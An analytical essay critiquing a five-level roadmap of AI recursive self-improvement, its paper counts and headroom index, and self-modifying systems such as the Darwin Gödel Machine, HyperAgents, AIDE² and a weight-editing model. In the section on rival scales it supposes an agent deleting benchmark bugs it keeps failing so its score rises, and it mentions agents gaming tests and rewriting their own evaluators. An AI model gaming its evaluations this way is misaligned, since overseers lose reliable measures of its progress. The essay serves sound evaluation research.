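The scale measures who makes the decisions, not how much anyone gains from them. The calendar agent could rise from Level 1 to Level 3 and get worse if it picks poorer fixes than the engineers did. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* similarly points out that, in recursive self-improvement, more participation by AI does not by itself demonstrate sustained improvement, and a change to one component need not improve a system's general ability to do research. Stronger outside improvers also did not consistently produce better results in the *RSI-Env* experiments.

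One defense of the scale is that people need to know both autonomy and gain, which are separate facts. A measure that combined them could give the same score to a strong system that engineers direct at every step and a weaker one that nobody directs, although the two systems need very different supervision. Researchers can report the gain alongside the level. *Compile Once, Run Cheap* does this by comparing a model that repairs its previous program with one that writes a new program from scratch. Repair gave the better result in all eight controlled comparisons. A further control suggested that most of the advantage came from having the previous program, and that feedback from the practice layouts added a little more.

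This defence works only if people don't treat the level as a score for progress, and some of the press has already presented the levels as a plan for improving AI. It also assumes that the scale describes autonomy well, which is not always true. A level shows which kinds of decision an AI makes but not how often people have to step in. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* discusses a robot that developed its own skills over 123 rounds. People repaired the harness about twice for each skill change the system accepted, and the robot never succeeded at the target task. Giving this system a high level because it proposed and tested its own changes would hide much of the human work. It would be useful to report the number of human interventions alongside any level.

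The second objection is that the scale combines several dimensions into a single sequence. Level 2 adds control over the choice of fix, Level 3 adds control over the source of experience, Level 4 adds a place where learning happens, and Level 5 adds a new object of change. These may not arrive in order. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) instead describes self-improving systems on three structural dimensions, and cautions that these dimensions need not increase together and are not levels of intelligence. Many current systems make lasting changes without modifying the procedures that generate, evaluate or admit future updates, according to the paper.

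The order of the levels makes some sense. An agent that can't diagnose its own weaknesses is unlikely to devise a better way of diagnosing them, so Level 2 is a natural step towards Level 5. Gathering experience also helps, because an agent needs some record of what worked before it can revise its method sensibly. And a single sequence is easier to remember than a table of dimensions. These reasons justify the order of Levels 1, 2, 3 and 5 as a rough guide to what tends to depend on what, but not the position of Level 4, as the frozen robot skills show. The levels therefore work better as five questions about a system than as a scale on which it has a single position.

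### A scale based on what changes

Kaiqi Wang and colleagues published a rival scale in a survey of self-evolving agents in September 2026, the same month as the roadmap. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* describes its five levels, L0 to L4, as running from changes to an agent's outputs up to changes to the criteria for evaluating it. An agent's level depends on what it changes, and the survey matches each level to outside audits and controls suited to that kind of change.

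The audit paper bases its four categories partly on this survey. At the calendar company, a second attempt at a failed repair is a *task-local* correction, the time-zone tool is a *persistent* change, and the new routine for finding weaknesses is a *structural* change. If the agent rewrote the 200 test bugs, that would be a *criterion* change, because it would alter what counts as success.

A scale of this sort can rank the same agent very differently from the roadmap. Suppose an engineer realises that the benchmark contains only bugs from July and tells the agent to add some from January. The agent changes the evaluation criteria, which are at the top of Wang's scale, but it is only at Level 1 on the roadmap because a person designed the update. Now suppose the agent discovers a weakness by itself, gathers its own examples, responds to corrections from customers, and as a result adds one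 line about time zones to its memory. It has reached Level 4 on the roadmap, but on Wang's scale it has made only an ordinary persistent change.

Wang's approach is more informative about the most advanced systems. According to 爱范儿, Level 5 covers changes to how an AI searches for solutions, evaluates results and organises its research. A system that changes its search can therefore share a level with one that changes its own tests, although it is much harder to know if the second has improved. If the calendar agent deletes the January bugs from its benchmark because it keeps failing them, its score will rise even though its repairs are no better, and the new score won't be comparable with the old one.

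The Red Queen Gödel Machine, a 2026 system in which agents and their evaluators develop together, checks each new evaluator against a fixed reference. This makes the evaluators comparable with one another, but it does not make the work they grade comparable. Panels that included the system's own reviewer or grader judged its writing and mathematical proofs. With the grader on the panel, the part of the system that writes proofs outscored a version that people had engineered. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* reports that when the researchers removed the grader, that part scored 4.03, roughly level with the engineered version's 4.08.

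Wang's scale is therefore more useful for choosing a test. A new tool needs to be tested on fresh bugs, a new improver by comparing the systems it produces, and a new evaluator against an outside reference that the system cannot alter. The roadmap is more useful for determining whether engineers or the agent chose the change. Neither scale is enough for the January bugs. An engineer who removed them could explain the decision and restore them, but an agent that removed them on its own initiative might leave the company with a rising score and no sign that anything was wrong.

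## Where today's research and models stand by the paper's own measures

The roadmap supports its five-level scale with two sets of measurements. First, the authors placed published papers and companies on the scale to gauge how much of their own improvement AI systems control. Second, they used benchmark scores to calculate a Headroom-Closed Index (HCI), which shows how much models have improved in each field and how much room for improvement remains.

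### The 491 papers

According to The Rundown AI, the authors placed 75.4 percent of the 491 papers at Levels 1 and 2 and 5.9 percent at Level 5. That works out to 370 papers in which people still decide what experience the AI learns from, 29 in which the AI changes its own method of improvement, and 92 at Levels 3 and 4.

The authors both chose and graded the papers, and The Rundown AI cautions that the figures describe their own classification. The figures depend as much on which papers the authors chose as on how they graded them. If they had added 200 papers on models that learn by a fixed, human-designed recipe, the Level 5 share would have dropped from 5.9 to 4.2 percent with the same number of Level 5 systems. The spread of the term "recursive self-improvement" also makes selection harder. *The Last Remote Sensing Model Built by Humans?* (2026), an October paper that cites the roadmap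 and adapts its title, proposes in its subtitle to cast any Earth observation task as recursive self-improvement. A survey that searched for the term would find more and more papers like this, whether or not the systems themselves had changed.

Grading is also uncertain, especially at the highest levels, where a single line in an agent's memory can determine the level. If a second team moved 12 of the 29 papers down a level, the Level 5 share would fall to 3.5 percent. The usual safeguard is to have two people grade every paper independently and publish how often they agree.

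A stricter definition could shrink the top group much further. On the roadmap, a new method can count as Level 5 even if it works no better than the old one. *Who Improves the Robot?* requires a system to show a recursive gain to reach Level 5, and places it at L0 if its lasting changes depend on people intervening or labelling data along the way. *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* grades the evidence from L0 to L3. Its top grade requires the revised improver to produce larger gains than the old one from the same starting learners, with equal resources and independent tests. The roadmap's Level 5 rating doesn't show how many of the 29 papers would pass either test.

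爱范儿 reports that most current work is at Levels 2 and 3, which seems to conflict with this count, but both can be right. For example, if 200 of the 370 papers at the two lowest levels were at Level 2, and 50 of the 92 at Levels 3 and 4 were at Level 3, then Levels 2 and 3 would hold 250 of the 491 papers, just over half. Separate counts for each level would be much harder to spin than these groupings, which make the field seem either barely started (Levels 1 and 2) or halfway up the scale (Levels 2 and 3).

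### Papers, tasks and working hours

Even if every paper were classified correctly, the counts would be a poor guide to what happens inside AI companies. They give a student's experiment on a small model the same weight as a system that a large laboratory uses every day, and they omit work that companies don't publish. The 5.9 percent figure for Level 5 is a share of papers, not a measure of how close AI is to Level 5.

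Anthropic's figures come closer to measuring how much of the work AI does. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), a paper on how AI companies transfer research decisions to their systems, quotes Anthropic as reporting that Claude "leads" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development and at least collaborates on more than 90 percent. Claude does not operate fully autonomously in any part of the work Anthropic measured. These categories don't correspond to the roadmap's levels. Claude could lead a project to speed up a training program, for example, without choosing any of the data its successor will learn from.

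A total share also doesn't show how AI-led work is distributed across projects. If Claude leads 26 percent of the work, it might lead about a quarter of the tasks in every project or all the tasks in about a quarter of the projects. The second case matters more for recursive self-improvement because a whole line of research could then advance without a person leading any of it. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* therefore recommends that companies report how autonomous AI is in each category of task and flag any line of research in which AI leads every task.

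One development team has rated its own work this way. *ZGCM-1* (2026), which presents an open model for mathematics and web research, contains 99 ratings of how autonomous AI was in 11 development tasks. The team used five levels, but it reserved its Level 5 for AI that also identifies research objectives and coordinates work across stages. Only one rating was a 5. The team agreed on Level 4 for running experiments and for deployment engineering, and Level 2 for designing the model's architecture and learning algorithm. The other seven tasks were at Level 3.

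The average of these levels is very close to 3, which describes most of the tasks well but not the two that matter most here, architecture and learning algorithms. Both are part of how a successor learns, and AI had the least autonomy in them. Huxiu's *AI是如何一步步学着改进自己的？* (2026), Zhao Zhimin's introduction to RSI, points to a similar pattern in AI4AI-Bench, a benchmark on which most agents still leave the core learning algorithm unchanged. The *ZGCM-1* ratings are one team's opinion of its own work, but they are more useful than a single level for the whole project would be.

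### Seventy-two companies and teams

The authors also reviewed 72 companies and teams, but had less information about them than about research papers. Papers normally explain their methods, while a company may publish only a result and a flattering description. Three well-known cases show how the definitions apply to real products and models.

DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model released in January 2025, fits Level 1. DeepSeek's researchers gave the model problems whose answers a program could check and rewarded it for correct answers. The model learned to reason at length, often going back to correct itself, although nobody wrote out those steps for it. But people chose the problems, the reward and the training procedure.

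Tencent's R-Zero generates more of its own experience. It starts with two copies of a model, a Challenger that writes problems and a Solver that tries each one several times. The Challenger earns the most reward when the Solver's answers are about evenly split, because such a problem is probably neither too easy nor impossible for the Solver. The Solver then trains on these problems, treating its most common answer as correct. This matches the roadmap's description of Level 3, in which the AI decides what to learn from. However, R-Zero has little of the freedom that defines Level 2, since its researchers fixed the way each copy learns. Its evaluator is also weak, because if the Solver makes the same mistake on most of its attempts at a problem, it will train on that mistake.

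Signals, from the American company Factory, analyses records of customers working with Factory's coding agent, looks for recurring signs of frustration and turns them into repair tasks for the agent. This is close to Level 4, provided that later versions keep the repairs. The level does not depend on how many of the repairs Factory's engineers approve.

None of these three changes its own method of improvement, unlike Level 5 candidates such as AIDE². They show why it would be risky to treat the review as a ranking of companies. DeepSeek's R1 fits a lower level than Factory's Signals, but that does not mean DeepSeek is behind Factory. R1 was one of the most capable reasoning models of its time, while Signals is a way of maintaining a product.

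Some of the paper's industrial cases include before-and-after figures. At Humanlaya, the share of critical defects fell from 9.0 to 3.7 percent over four rounds of improvement. Customers would probably notice that drop, but it doesn't show that the improver got better. An improver that never changed and removed a fifth of the remaining defects each round would also bring the share down to about 3.7 percent, through 7.2, 5.8 and 4.6.

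The significance of the Humanlaya figures also depends on how many items the company inspected. If it inspected 100 items each time, the difference between nine defects and about four could easily be chance, but if it inspected 1,000, the difference between 90 and 37 would be very unlikely to be. The samples would also have to be equally difficult and the inspectors would have to apply the same standard each time, ideally without knowing which round an item came from.

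The case from Hunyuan, Tencent's family of models, is about training. Tencent worked with nanochat, a small open-source program for training a chat model, and the loss fell from 0.9109 to 0.9015 bits per byte. This is the average number of bits a model would need to encode each byte of text, so a lower number means better predictions. A million bytes of text, about the length of two novels, would take roughly 112.7 kilobytes to encode instead of 113.9.

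An improvement of 1 percent can be valuable in pretraining, where developers work hard for small gains, but it can also be due to chance. Two runs of the same program with different random starting weights end with slightly different losses, so Tencent's gain has to be larger than this variation. If an agent tried hundreds of changes and kept whichever did best on one piece of text, some of the gain could also come from fitting that text. A test on text that wasn't used to choose the changes would show whether it did. Developers would then have to find out if the changes also help a model thousands of times larger.

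The case's level depends on who chose the changes. It is at Level 1 if researchers specified them and an agent typed them in, and at least Level 2 if the agent studied the program and picked them itself. The loss of 0.9015 doesn't show which of these happened. The Rundown AI suggests that future claims of RSI should include how much of the research a system completed, how long it took, what it cost and how much human help it needed. Readers could then judge cases like Humanlaya's and Hunyuan's.

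### How the Headroom-Closed Index works

The HCI measures progress as a share of the improvement that was possible when the benchmark was new, because a ten-point gain means different things on different tests. A model that goes from 20 to 30 percent has eliminated an eighth of its errors, while one that goes from 85 to 95 percent has eliminated two thirds.

It needs a starting point, or baseline. The authors use the 90th percentile of the scores in a benchmark's first year, the score that about nine in ten of the models tested that year did not exceed. This is a little below the top score, so one exceptional result doesn't determine the baseline. If the baseline is *b*, the room for improvement at the start is 100 − *b*. If the current score is *s*, models have since gained *s* − *b*. The index is the second quantity as a percentage of the first:

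HCI = 100 × (*s* − *b*) / (100 − *b*)

Suppose the baseline is 60 and the best model now scores 80. It has gained 20 of a possible 40 points, so the HCI is 50. If the score on another benchmark rises from a baseline of 90 to 95, the HCI is also 50, because in both cases models make half as many errors as they did at the baseline. The HCI is 100 for a perfect score, 0 for a score equal to the baseline, and negative for a score below the baseline.

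By the 2026 figures, models have closed 91.9% of the original gap in cybersecurity, 86.4% in mathematics, 52.6% in software engineering and 39.9% in tool use, which covers how well models operate other software.

Each field's value combines several benchmarks, and the rule for combining them can make a large difference. If a field has three benchmarks with an HCI of 95, 90 and 25, their mean is 70 and their median is 90, because the low value on the hard test pulls down the mean but has little effect on the median. Adding a new benchmark also changes the result. Its index starts near zero, since the best models can't be far above a baseline taken from the same year. If a field has two benchmarks at 80 and researchers add one at 5, the mean falls to 55 although no model has got worse.

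Any index that combines different tasks has this problem. In July 2026 OpenAI introduced its own RSI Index, on which GPT-5.6 Sol scored 57.9 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 41.7 percent. Its tasks include debugging research systems, running machine learning experiments and helping to improve another model. OpenAI has not published the full set of tasks, their weights or the formula that combines them. Huxiu therefore warns against reading 57.9 percent as a pass rate or as the share of RSI that is complete. The HCI is easier to criticise because it has a public formula for each benchmark, but an HCI of 86.4 doesn't mean that AI can do 86.4 percent of mathematics.

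### Late baselines, saturated tests and wrong answers

The baseline depends heavily on when a benchmark appeared. Suppose the best model now scores 80 on two equally hard tests. If researchers released the first when good models scored 10, its HCI is 78. If they released the second when good models scored 70, its HCI is only 33, because models had made most of their progress before it appeared. This effect could explain some of the difference between cybersecurity at 91.9 and tool use at 39.9, so the values alone don't show that models are better at cybersecurity.

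Fast progress makes this worse, because scores can rise a great deal within the first year. If most of the models tested that year arrive near the end of it, the 90th percentile will already include much of the improvement that the index is supposed to measure. The choice of models also matters, because adding a dozen weak models to the first year's results could lower the 90th percentile and raise the HCI.

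Different problems arise when a test is *saturated*, meaning that models already score close to the maximum. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026) introduced Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions, partly because models already scored above 90 percent on the popular test MMLU. Each extra point of score adds 12.5 points to the HCI if a benchmark's baseline is 92, but only 1.25 if the baseline is 20. A tiny gain on an easy test can therefore raise the HCI more than a much larger gain on a hard one.

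*RSI Arena* (2026) uses a similar measure and avoids the problem by leaving out some tests. AI agents train a basic model, and researchers measure how much of the gap they close between that model and a finished one from the chip company Nvidia. The researchers had 16 capability benchmarks but used only the 12 on which Nvidia's model led by more than ten points, because the other four would have required dividing by a small or negative number. They took the median of the 12 results. The HCI could adopt a similar rule, for example by excluding benchmarks with a baseline above 90.

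The formula also assumes that 100 is an achievable score, which it often isn't. Suppose 5 percent of the answers in a benchmark's key are wrong. A model that answers every question correctly will score about 95. Its HCI will be 87.5 with a baseline of 60 and only 50 with a baseline of 90, even though it has no room to improve. Replacing 100 in the formula with the highest score an error-free model could get would fix this, but someone has to check the answer key to find that score.

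This matters more as models improve. *MetaRSI / RSI2* reports that models took two years to reach the low nineties on a set of graduate-level science questions, well above the 65 to 74 percent that human experts scored. At that level, few people are qualified to judge whether a disputed answer is the model's mistake or the examiner's.

### A projection that favours the weakest fields

The paper also uses the HCI to project how much each field could gain from recursive self-improvement:

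*R* = 100 − 0.22 × (100 − HCI)

The part in brackets is the headroom that a field has left. Multiplying it by 0.22 means assuming that self-improving AI would close 78 percent of it. The HCI only measures what models have already done, so the 0.22 has to be a separate assumption, and it is the same for every field.

| Field | HCI in 2026 | Headroom left | Projected value (*R*) | Projected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
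| Cybersecurity | 91.9 | 8.1 | 98.2 | 6.3 |
| Mathematics | 86.4 | 13.6 | 97.0 | 10.6 |
| Software engineering | 52.6 | 47.4 | 89.6 | 37.0 |
| Tool use | 39.9 | 60.1 | 86.8 | 46.9 |

Tool use has a projected gain more than seven times that of cybersecurity. The projected gain, *R* − HCI, simplifies to 0.78 × (100 − HCI), so a field with a lower HCI always gains more, as it would with any other fixed fraction in place of 0.78. The difference is therefore not evidence about where self-improving AI would help most. The formula also keeps the fields in the same order but narrows the gap between the first and last from 52.0 points to 11.4.

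Assuming that AI removes a fixed proportion of the remaining errors has some merit, because it prevents any field from passing 100 and reflects how little a field with few errors left has to gain. The projection is harmless as an illustration of how much room there is, but using it as a forecast requires evidence that 78 percent is realistic and that the figure is similar across fields. In software engineering, models would have to close a larger share of the remaining gap than they have closed of the original gap since the benchmarks' first year.

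A few experiments can be roughly compared with the projection. For a single benchmark, the baseline cancels out, and a score of *s* should rise to 100 − 0.22 × (100 − *s*), which closes 78% of the gap to 100. A system's scores before and after are therefore enough to calculate the share of the gap it closed. *RSI-Env* reports these scores for SimpleQA and for Terminal-Bench 2.1, a benchmark of command-line tasks. 虎嗅网 reports them for ELITE, a system that improves its own harness, on the software engineering benchmark SWE-bench Pro.

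| System and benchmark | Before | After | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| *RSI-Env*, SimpleQA | 82.0 | 88.0 | 33% |
| *RSI-Env*, Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 12.4 | 14.6 | 2.5% |
| The same, with feedback from benchmarks | 12.4 | 18.0 | 6.4% |
| ELITE, SWE-bench Pro | 60.0 | 85.6 | 64% |
| The roadmap's projection | any | any | 78% |

The shares of the remaining gap closed range from 2.5 to 64 percent, so a single figure for every field looks unrealistic. On the two *RSI-Env* benchmarks, the formula predicts a gain of 14 points on SimpleQA and 68 on Terminal-Bench, which had far more headroom. The agents instead gained more on SimpleQA, with 6.0 points against 2.2 on Terminal-Bench, or 5.6 with feedback. These were single research systems working for a limited time, so the results don't rule out larger gains later. If each round closed a third of the remaining gap, as on SimpleQA, four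 rounds would close more than 78 percent of the original gap. At the Terminal-Bench rate of 2.5 percent, it would take about 60 rounds.

The table also leaves out the scores that fell. In *RSI-Env*, the agent told to improve its knowledge raised its SimpleQA score, but its score on GPQA Diamond, a hard science test, fell to 53.0 percent. An agent with a completely open goal dropped from 82.0 to 77.2 percent on SimpleQA and from 12.4 to 9.0 percent on Terminal-Bench. The agent with benchmark feedback did best on Terminal-Bench but dropped to 65.6 percent on SimpleQA, which nearly doubled its errors on that test. In the projection every field improves at once, but in these runs gains in one area often came with losses in another.

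ELITE's result is much more favourable to the roadmap. It came close to the projected 78 percent without any change to the underlying model, which suggests that the September value for software engineering was already going out of date by late November. On SWE-bench Pro, ELITE would have raised the HCI from 47 to 81 with a baseline of 25, or from 20 to 71 with a baseline of 50. If the whole field had closed the same 64 percent of its gap, its HCI would have risen from 52.6 to 83, but one benchmark isn't enough to show that it did.

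The updated values depend on which scores are compared. *MetaRSI / RSI2* puts the best models at about 55 percent on Humanity's Last Exam from memory and about 65 percent with tools such as web search. With a baseline of 20, the HCI would be 44 without tools and 56 with them. The same paper warns about its own figure for the humanities, where it had to use a score of 5.2 percent from a much older model, o3-mini. Comparing that score with the newer ones would make AI look very weak at the humanities, but much of the difference comes from the age of the model.

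*MetaRSI / RSI2* also gives a reason to doubt that the weakest fields would gain most. It examined 22 fields and found 55 closed improvement loops, concentrated where results are easy to verify, not where models are strongest or weakest. Robotic manipulation has had a closed loop despite scoring only 12.8, and so has single-cell genomics, which scores 52.8. Eight fields have never had one, yet under the roadmap's formula 78 percent of the gap would close in all eight.

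## Systems that rewrite their own method of improvement

Coding is one of the fields where developers have closed an improvement loop. It is especially suited to self-improvement because an agent's harness is itself code, so an agent that can fix bugs in other software can, in principle, fix bugs in its own harness. Three research systems that work this way are the main candidates for Level 5: the Darwin Gödel Machine (2025), HyperAgents (2026) and AIDE² (2026). All three rewrite the harness but leave the model's weights unchanged. A fourth system, from November 2026, edits its weights instead.

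Whether each system reaches Level 5 depends on who proposes the changes and whether the changes it keeps affect how it finds the next change.

### An agent that edits its own code

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine had to prove that a rewrite was useful before making it. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the proof with a test. The team included researchers at the University of British Columbia and the Japanese company Sakana AI. Their system, the DGM, starts with one simple coding agent, which runs on the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet and has a tool for running commands and another for editing files. Each round has five steps:

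1. The system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents, favouring those with high scores and few children.
2. A fixed prompt has a model read the log of a benchmark task the parent attempted and suggest one feature that would make the agent better at coding in general.
3. The parent writes this feature into a copy of its own code, which becomes the child.
4. The child tries ten benchmark tasks, and more if it does well.
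5. The child joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code.

A child can join with a lower score than its parent. This lets the system keep a feature that is useless at first but might help later, such as a search tool that becomes useful only once the agent can handle long files.

Over 80 rounds, the Darwin Gödel Machine raised its best score from 20.0 to 50.0 percent on SWE-bench, a set of programming tasks in Python, and from 14.2 to 30.7 percent on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. The agents gave themselves better editing tools, ways to manage long contexts and a form of peer review. The full system beat two controls. In the first, the original agent wrote every change, so the agent making the changes never improved. The second had no archive and always built on its latest agent.

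Those scores are low by today's standards, but the algorithm is less outdated than the model it ran on. 虎嗅网 reports that the DGM reached 86.7 percent on the newer SWE-bench Pro, slightly more than ELITE, although ELITE needed only about a ninth of the time.

The DGM meets part of the Level 5 definition. If a parent gives itself a better editing tool, its children use that tool to edit themselves, so the change reaches the improver and later versions inherit it. But the DGM cannot change the prompt used to decide what to improve, the rule for picking parents, the benchmark or the model. At the calendar company, this would be an agent that can upgrade the tools it uses to repair itself but has to follow the engineers' routine for finding weaknesses.

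It also depends on the assumption that an agent with a higher coding score is better at improving itself, which isn't always true. According to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), a later variant called the Huxley-Gödel Machine addresses this mismatch between benchmark score and potential for self-improvement. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) explains that the variant rates an agent by its clade, a biologist's term for an ancestor and all its descendants. An agent with a mediocre score can therefore be chosen as a parent if its descendants do well. The variant scored 88.3 percent on SWE-bench Pro, 1.6 points above the DGM, but that lead is too small to settle which rule is better.

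### An improver that can rewrite itself

The DGM's assumption makes little sense outside coding, since an agent that gets better at writing poetry doesn't become better at editing its own code. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from Meta with some of the same researchers, dropped the assumption by making the improver itself editable.

A *hyperagent* is one program with two parts. The *task agent* does the work, such as reviewing a paper, while the *meta agent* modifies the program, including its own code. The first meta agent has almost no built-in method for improving the program. It is given an instruction to modify any part of the code, the location of earlier results, and the number of rounds left. If it needs a routine for diagnosing failures or remembering what worked, it has to write one.

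Like the DGM, the system keeps an archive and picks parents by a fixed rule. It gives each agent a weight

*w* = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(*α* − *m*))) × 1 / (1 + *n*)

where *α* is the agent's score, *m* is the average of the three best scores in the archive, and *n* is the number of working children the agent already has. Suppose *m* is 0.60. An agent that scores 0.60 and has three children gets a weight of 0.125, while one that scores 0.50 and has no children gets 0.269. The system is about twice as likely to pick the weaker agent, because it has hardly explored what that agent's code could lead to.

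Hyperagents can change their prompts, tools, memory, error handling and number of model calls. They can't change the model, the tasks, the evaluator, the number of rounds or, in the main experiments, the rule for picking parents.

The researchers ran each method five times, for 100 rounds each, on two jobs at once. In the first, agents predict whether a conference accepted a research paper. In the second, they write a reward function, the formula that scores a simulated four-legged robot as it learns to move. During the runs, agents had to write rewards for walking forward. In the final test, they had to write one that would make the robot raise its body as high as possible. The table gives median scores on test tasks that were not used in the runs.

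| Method | Paper review | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Frozen improver (the first meta agent makes every change) | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents without an archive | 0.0 | 0.116 |
| Original DGM | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| DGM with a prompt that people adapted to these jobs | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| Existing solution designed by people | 0.630 | 0.348 |

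The hyperagents clearly beat the frozen improver. Their lead over the hand-adapted DGM was not statistically significant, but they didn't need people to adapt them. In coding, they improved about as much as the DGM, with their Polyglot score rising from 8.4 to 26.7 percent in 80 rounds.

The starting agent scored zero on paper review because it didn't give its answers in the required format, so the zeros don't measure what the model knew about papers. There are only two possible answers, so an agent that fixed the format and then guessed at random would score about 0.5. Fixing the format could account for most of the rise to 0.710.

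A second experiment is better evidence that the meta agents had become better at improving other agents. Zhang and colleagues took meta agents from the finished runs, stopped them from changing, and gave each 50 rounds to build an agent that grades solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems, a task none of them had worked on before. The best agents they built scored a median of 0.630, while those built by the original meta agent scored 0.0. Almost all of the improvement came from the new meta agent. Transferring it alone produced a gain of 0.620, while transferring only the new task agent produced a gain of 0.100.

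The meta agents had written themselves a tracker to compare scores across generations and a memory to store lessons. In one memory entry, an agent noted that its 55th generation was the most accurate at reviewing papers but rejected too many, that the 64th was better balanced, and that it should combine the two. It later found that it had overcorrected, with the 66th generation accepting 94 percent of papers and accuracy down to 52 percent.

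This result has weaknesses too. The starting agent for mathematics also scored 0.0 because of its answer format, so part of the new meta agents' skill may be that they reliably find and fix such basic faults. Their advantage also shrank with time. After 200 rounds of further changes, systems that began with the improved versions reached 0.640 and systems that began from scratch reached 0.610, which is not a significant difference. The improved versions seem to have sped up early progress without raising the level the systems could eventually reach. The experiment limits the number of rounds, but an improved hyperagent can make more model calls in each round, so extra compute may explain some of the gain.

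The researchers also started one run from a strong human-designed grader that already used the right format. Hyperagents raised its accuracy on the full benchmark from 56.1 to 60.1 percent. This gain is much smaller, but it is probably closer to what the method can add to a system that already works.

HyperAgents fits the Level 5 definition better than the other systems here. It changes how it finds and makes improvements, later versions inherit the new method, and the new method beat the old one on an unfamiliar task. It doesn't control how it is evaluated or, except in a preliminary experiment, which versions are used to produce new ones. Zhang and colleagues say that their results do not establish self-accelerating improvement.

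### Eight days without supervision

In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to an agent that does AI research. Their employer, Weco AI, had spent two years developing such an agent by hand. Their system, AIDE², has two loops.

In the inner loop, a research agent receives code and a score to improve, such as the accuracy of a machine learning model. It tries one change after another until its budget runs out, then submits a solution. In the outer loop, a second agent rewrites the research agent's code. The system tests the rewritten agent on three kinds of task: training models, devising algorithms for competition-style puzzles, and improving the harnesses of other agents. If the rewritten agent's average grade beats the best so far, it becomes the starting point for the next rewrite.

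Two rules make the grades more trustworthy. Every research agent gets the same dollar budget for a given task, which has to cover both its model calls and running its solutions, so it can't win by spending more. The research agent also sees only a public score, while the outer loop grades it on hidden data. About a quarter of the graded rewrites that the system rejected had beaten the current best agent on the public score, so a system without hidden data could have kept many changes that didn't help.

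Weco left AIDE² running for eight days. The outer agent proposed 99 rewrites, and the system kept seven, the first at step 2 and the last at step 85. The grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, passing the 0.749 that Weco's hand-built agent scored. This was the most productive of three complete runs; the other two kept two and four rewrites.

The original agent always built on its highest-scoring solution. The final agent, version 85, uses five strategies, including a conservative one and one that rewrites code aggressively, and divides its attempts between strategies that have done well and those it has rarely tried. Every five steps, it also continues its best solution under a different strategy, in case the current one has stalled. It reads a short summary of its earlier attempts instead of the full history. On two benchmarks, this made its prompts about 50 times shorter by the end of a run, which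 left more of the budget for new attempts.

Weco then tested four agents on benchmarks that had not been used to choose the rewrites. The ± figures are standard errors.

| Agent | ALE-Bench (algorithms) | MLE-Bench (machine learning) | FML-Bench (research code) | WeatherBench 2 (forecasting) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1536 ± 33 | 0.678 ± 0.006 | 15.0 ± 0.9 | 0.262 ± 0.205 |
| Version 47 | 1713 ± 26 | 0.730 ± 0.005 | 19.7 ± 1.2 | 0.798 ± 0.003 |
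| Version 85 | 1790 ± 9 | 0.722 ± 0.011 | 19.9 ± 1.1 | 0.793 ± 0.005 |
| Weco's hand-built agent | 1511 ± 35 | 0.708 ± 0.007 | 19.6 ± 1.0 | 0.404 ± 0.193 |

Both new versions beat the original on all four benchmarks. The forecasting result is the most surprising, because nothing in the selection tasks resembled weather models. However, it comes from one task with three attempts per agent. On a separate set of tasks, the later versions also gamed their tests less often than the original.

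The comparison with the hand-built agent is less impressive than it looks, because version 85 only matched that agent on FML-Bench, and on ALE-Bench the hand-built agent did no better than the original. Version 47 scored slightly higher than version 85 on two benchmarks, so there is little sign that the last two rewrites helped on tasks other than algorithms.

Tests like these are expensive. On ALE-Bench alone, each agent made 100 attempts at up to $5 each, or up to $500 per agent. Srikanth and colleagues do not give a total cost for the eight-day run, but they say that repeating it enough times to draw firmer conclusions would be prohibitively expensive.

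AIDE² fits Level 5 less well than its reputation suggests, because the agent making the improvements never changed during the eight-day run. Weco built that agent by hand, and it wrote all 99 rewrites. Each improved agent was only the code that the hand-built agent edited next, although 虎嗅网 described it as taking over the next round of research. The calendar company would be in the same position if one agent kept upgrading the company's bug fixer but never upgraded itself.

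AIDE² is a candidate because both agents do the same kind of work, so an improved research agent can take over the outer loop. Weco tried this with version 47, which nearly tied with the hand-built agent. Version 47 got close to its final grade in about 20 steps, compared with about 40 for the hand-built agent, but with only three runs each, this difference could easily be chance. AIDE² discovers better research methods and passes them on, but people had to put version 47 in charge of the outer loop, and doing so brought no clear benefit.

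### Changing weights instead of the harness

In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3.5 27B, an open model with 27 billion weights, edit itself. They blocked ordinary training, so the model had to write short programs that changed particular weights.

At the start of a session, the model receives a report on its answers to practice math problems. It can then inspect its weights, compare its internal states on different answers, and test an edit by answering the same problems with and without it. It can run itself up to 20 times in total. In the later sessions, a program also tests the finished edit once on reserved problems, and the model then chooses whether to submit or withdraw it.

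The model's main weakness was that it often failed to finish its answers. In one session's report, 80.5 percent of its answers hit the length limit, but 96 percent of those it completed were correct. On one test problem, the unedited model repeated the same sentence 549 times.

In that session, the model compared its internal state on 20 finished answers with its state on 20 unfinished ones, at the eighth of its 64 layers. The difference between the two averages gave it a direction, *u*, that points from answers that finish towards answers that don't. It then replaced two of the layer's weight matrices, *W*, with

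*W* − 0.05*uu*ᵀ*W*

Here *uu*ᵀ*W* is the part of the matrix that produces output along *u*, so the edit weakens that part by 5 percent. Accuracy rose from 57.2 to 58.3 percent on 490 unseen problems, with eight attempts at each.

A later session produced a simpler and better edit, which raised one group of weights by 0.5 in every layer of one type. Accuracy rose from the same starting point to 63.8 percent. Fewer answers ran into the length limit, so the model probably got better at finishing its answers rather than at mathematics. The improvement is still useful, and unlike a longer prompt, it doesn't make each answer more expensive to generate. The sessions that produced the largest gains took a few hours on one GPU, the type of chip that runs these models.

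Each of the eight sessions started from the original weights, so no edited model ever worked on the next edit. The model withdrew its edit in five sessions. The score never fell because each of the three edits it submitted scored higher than the one it replaced. 虎嗅网 summarised the work as eight consecutive rounds of improvement, which makes it sound more recursive than it was.

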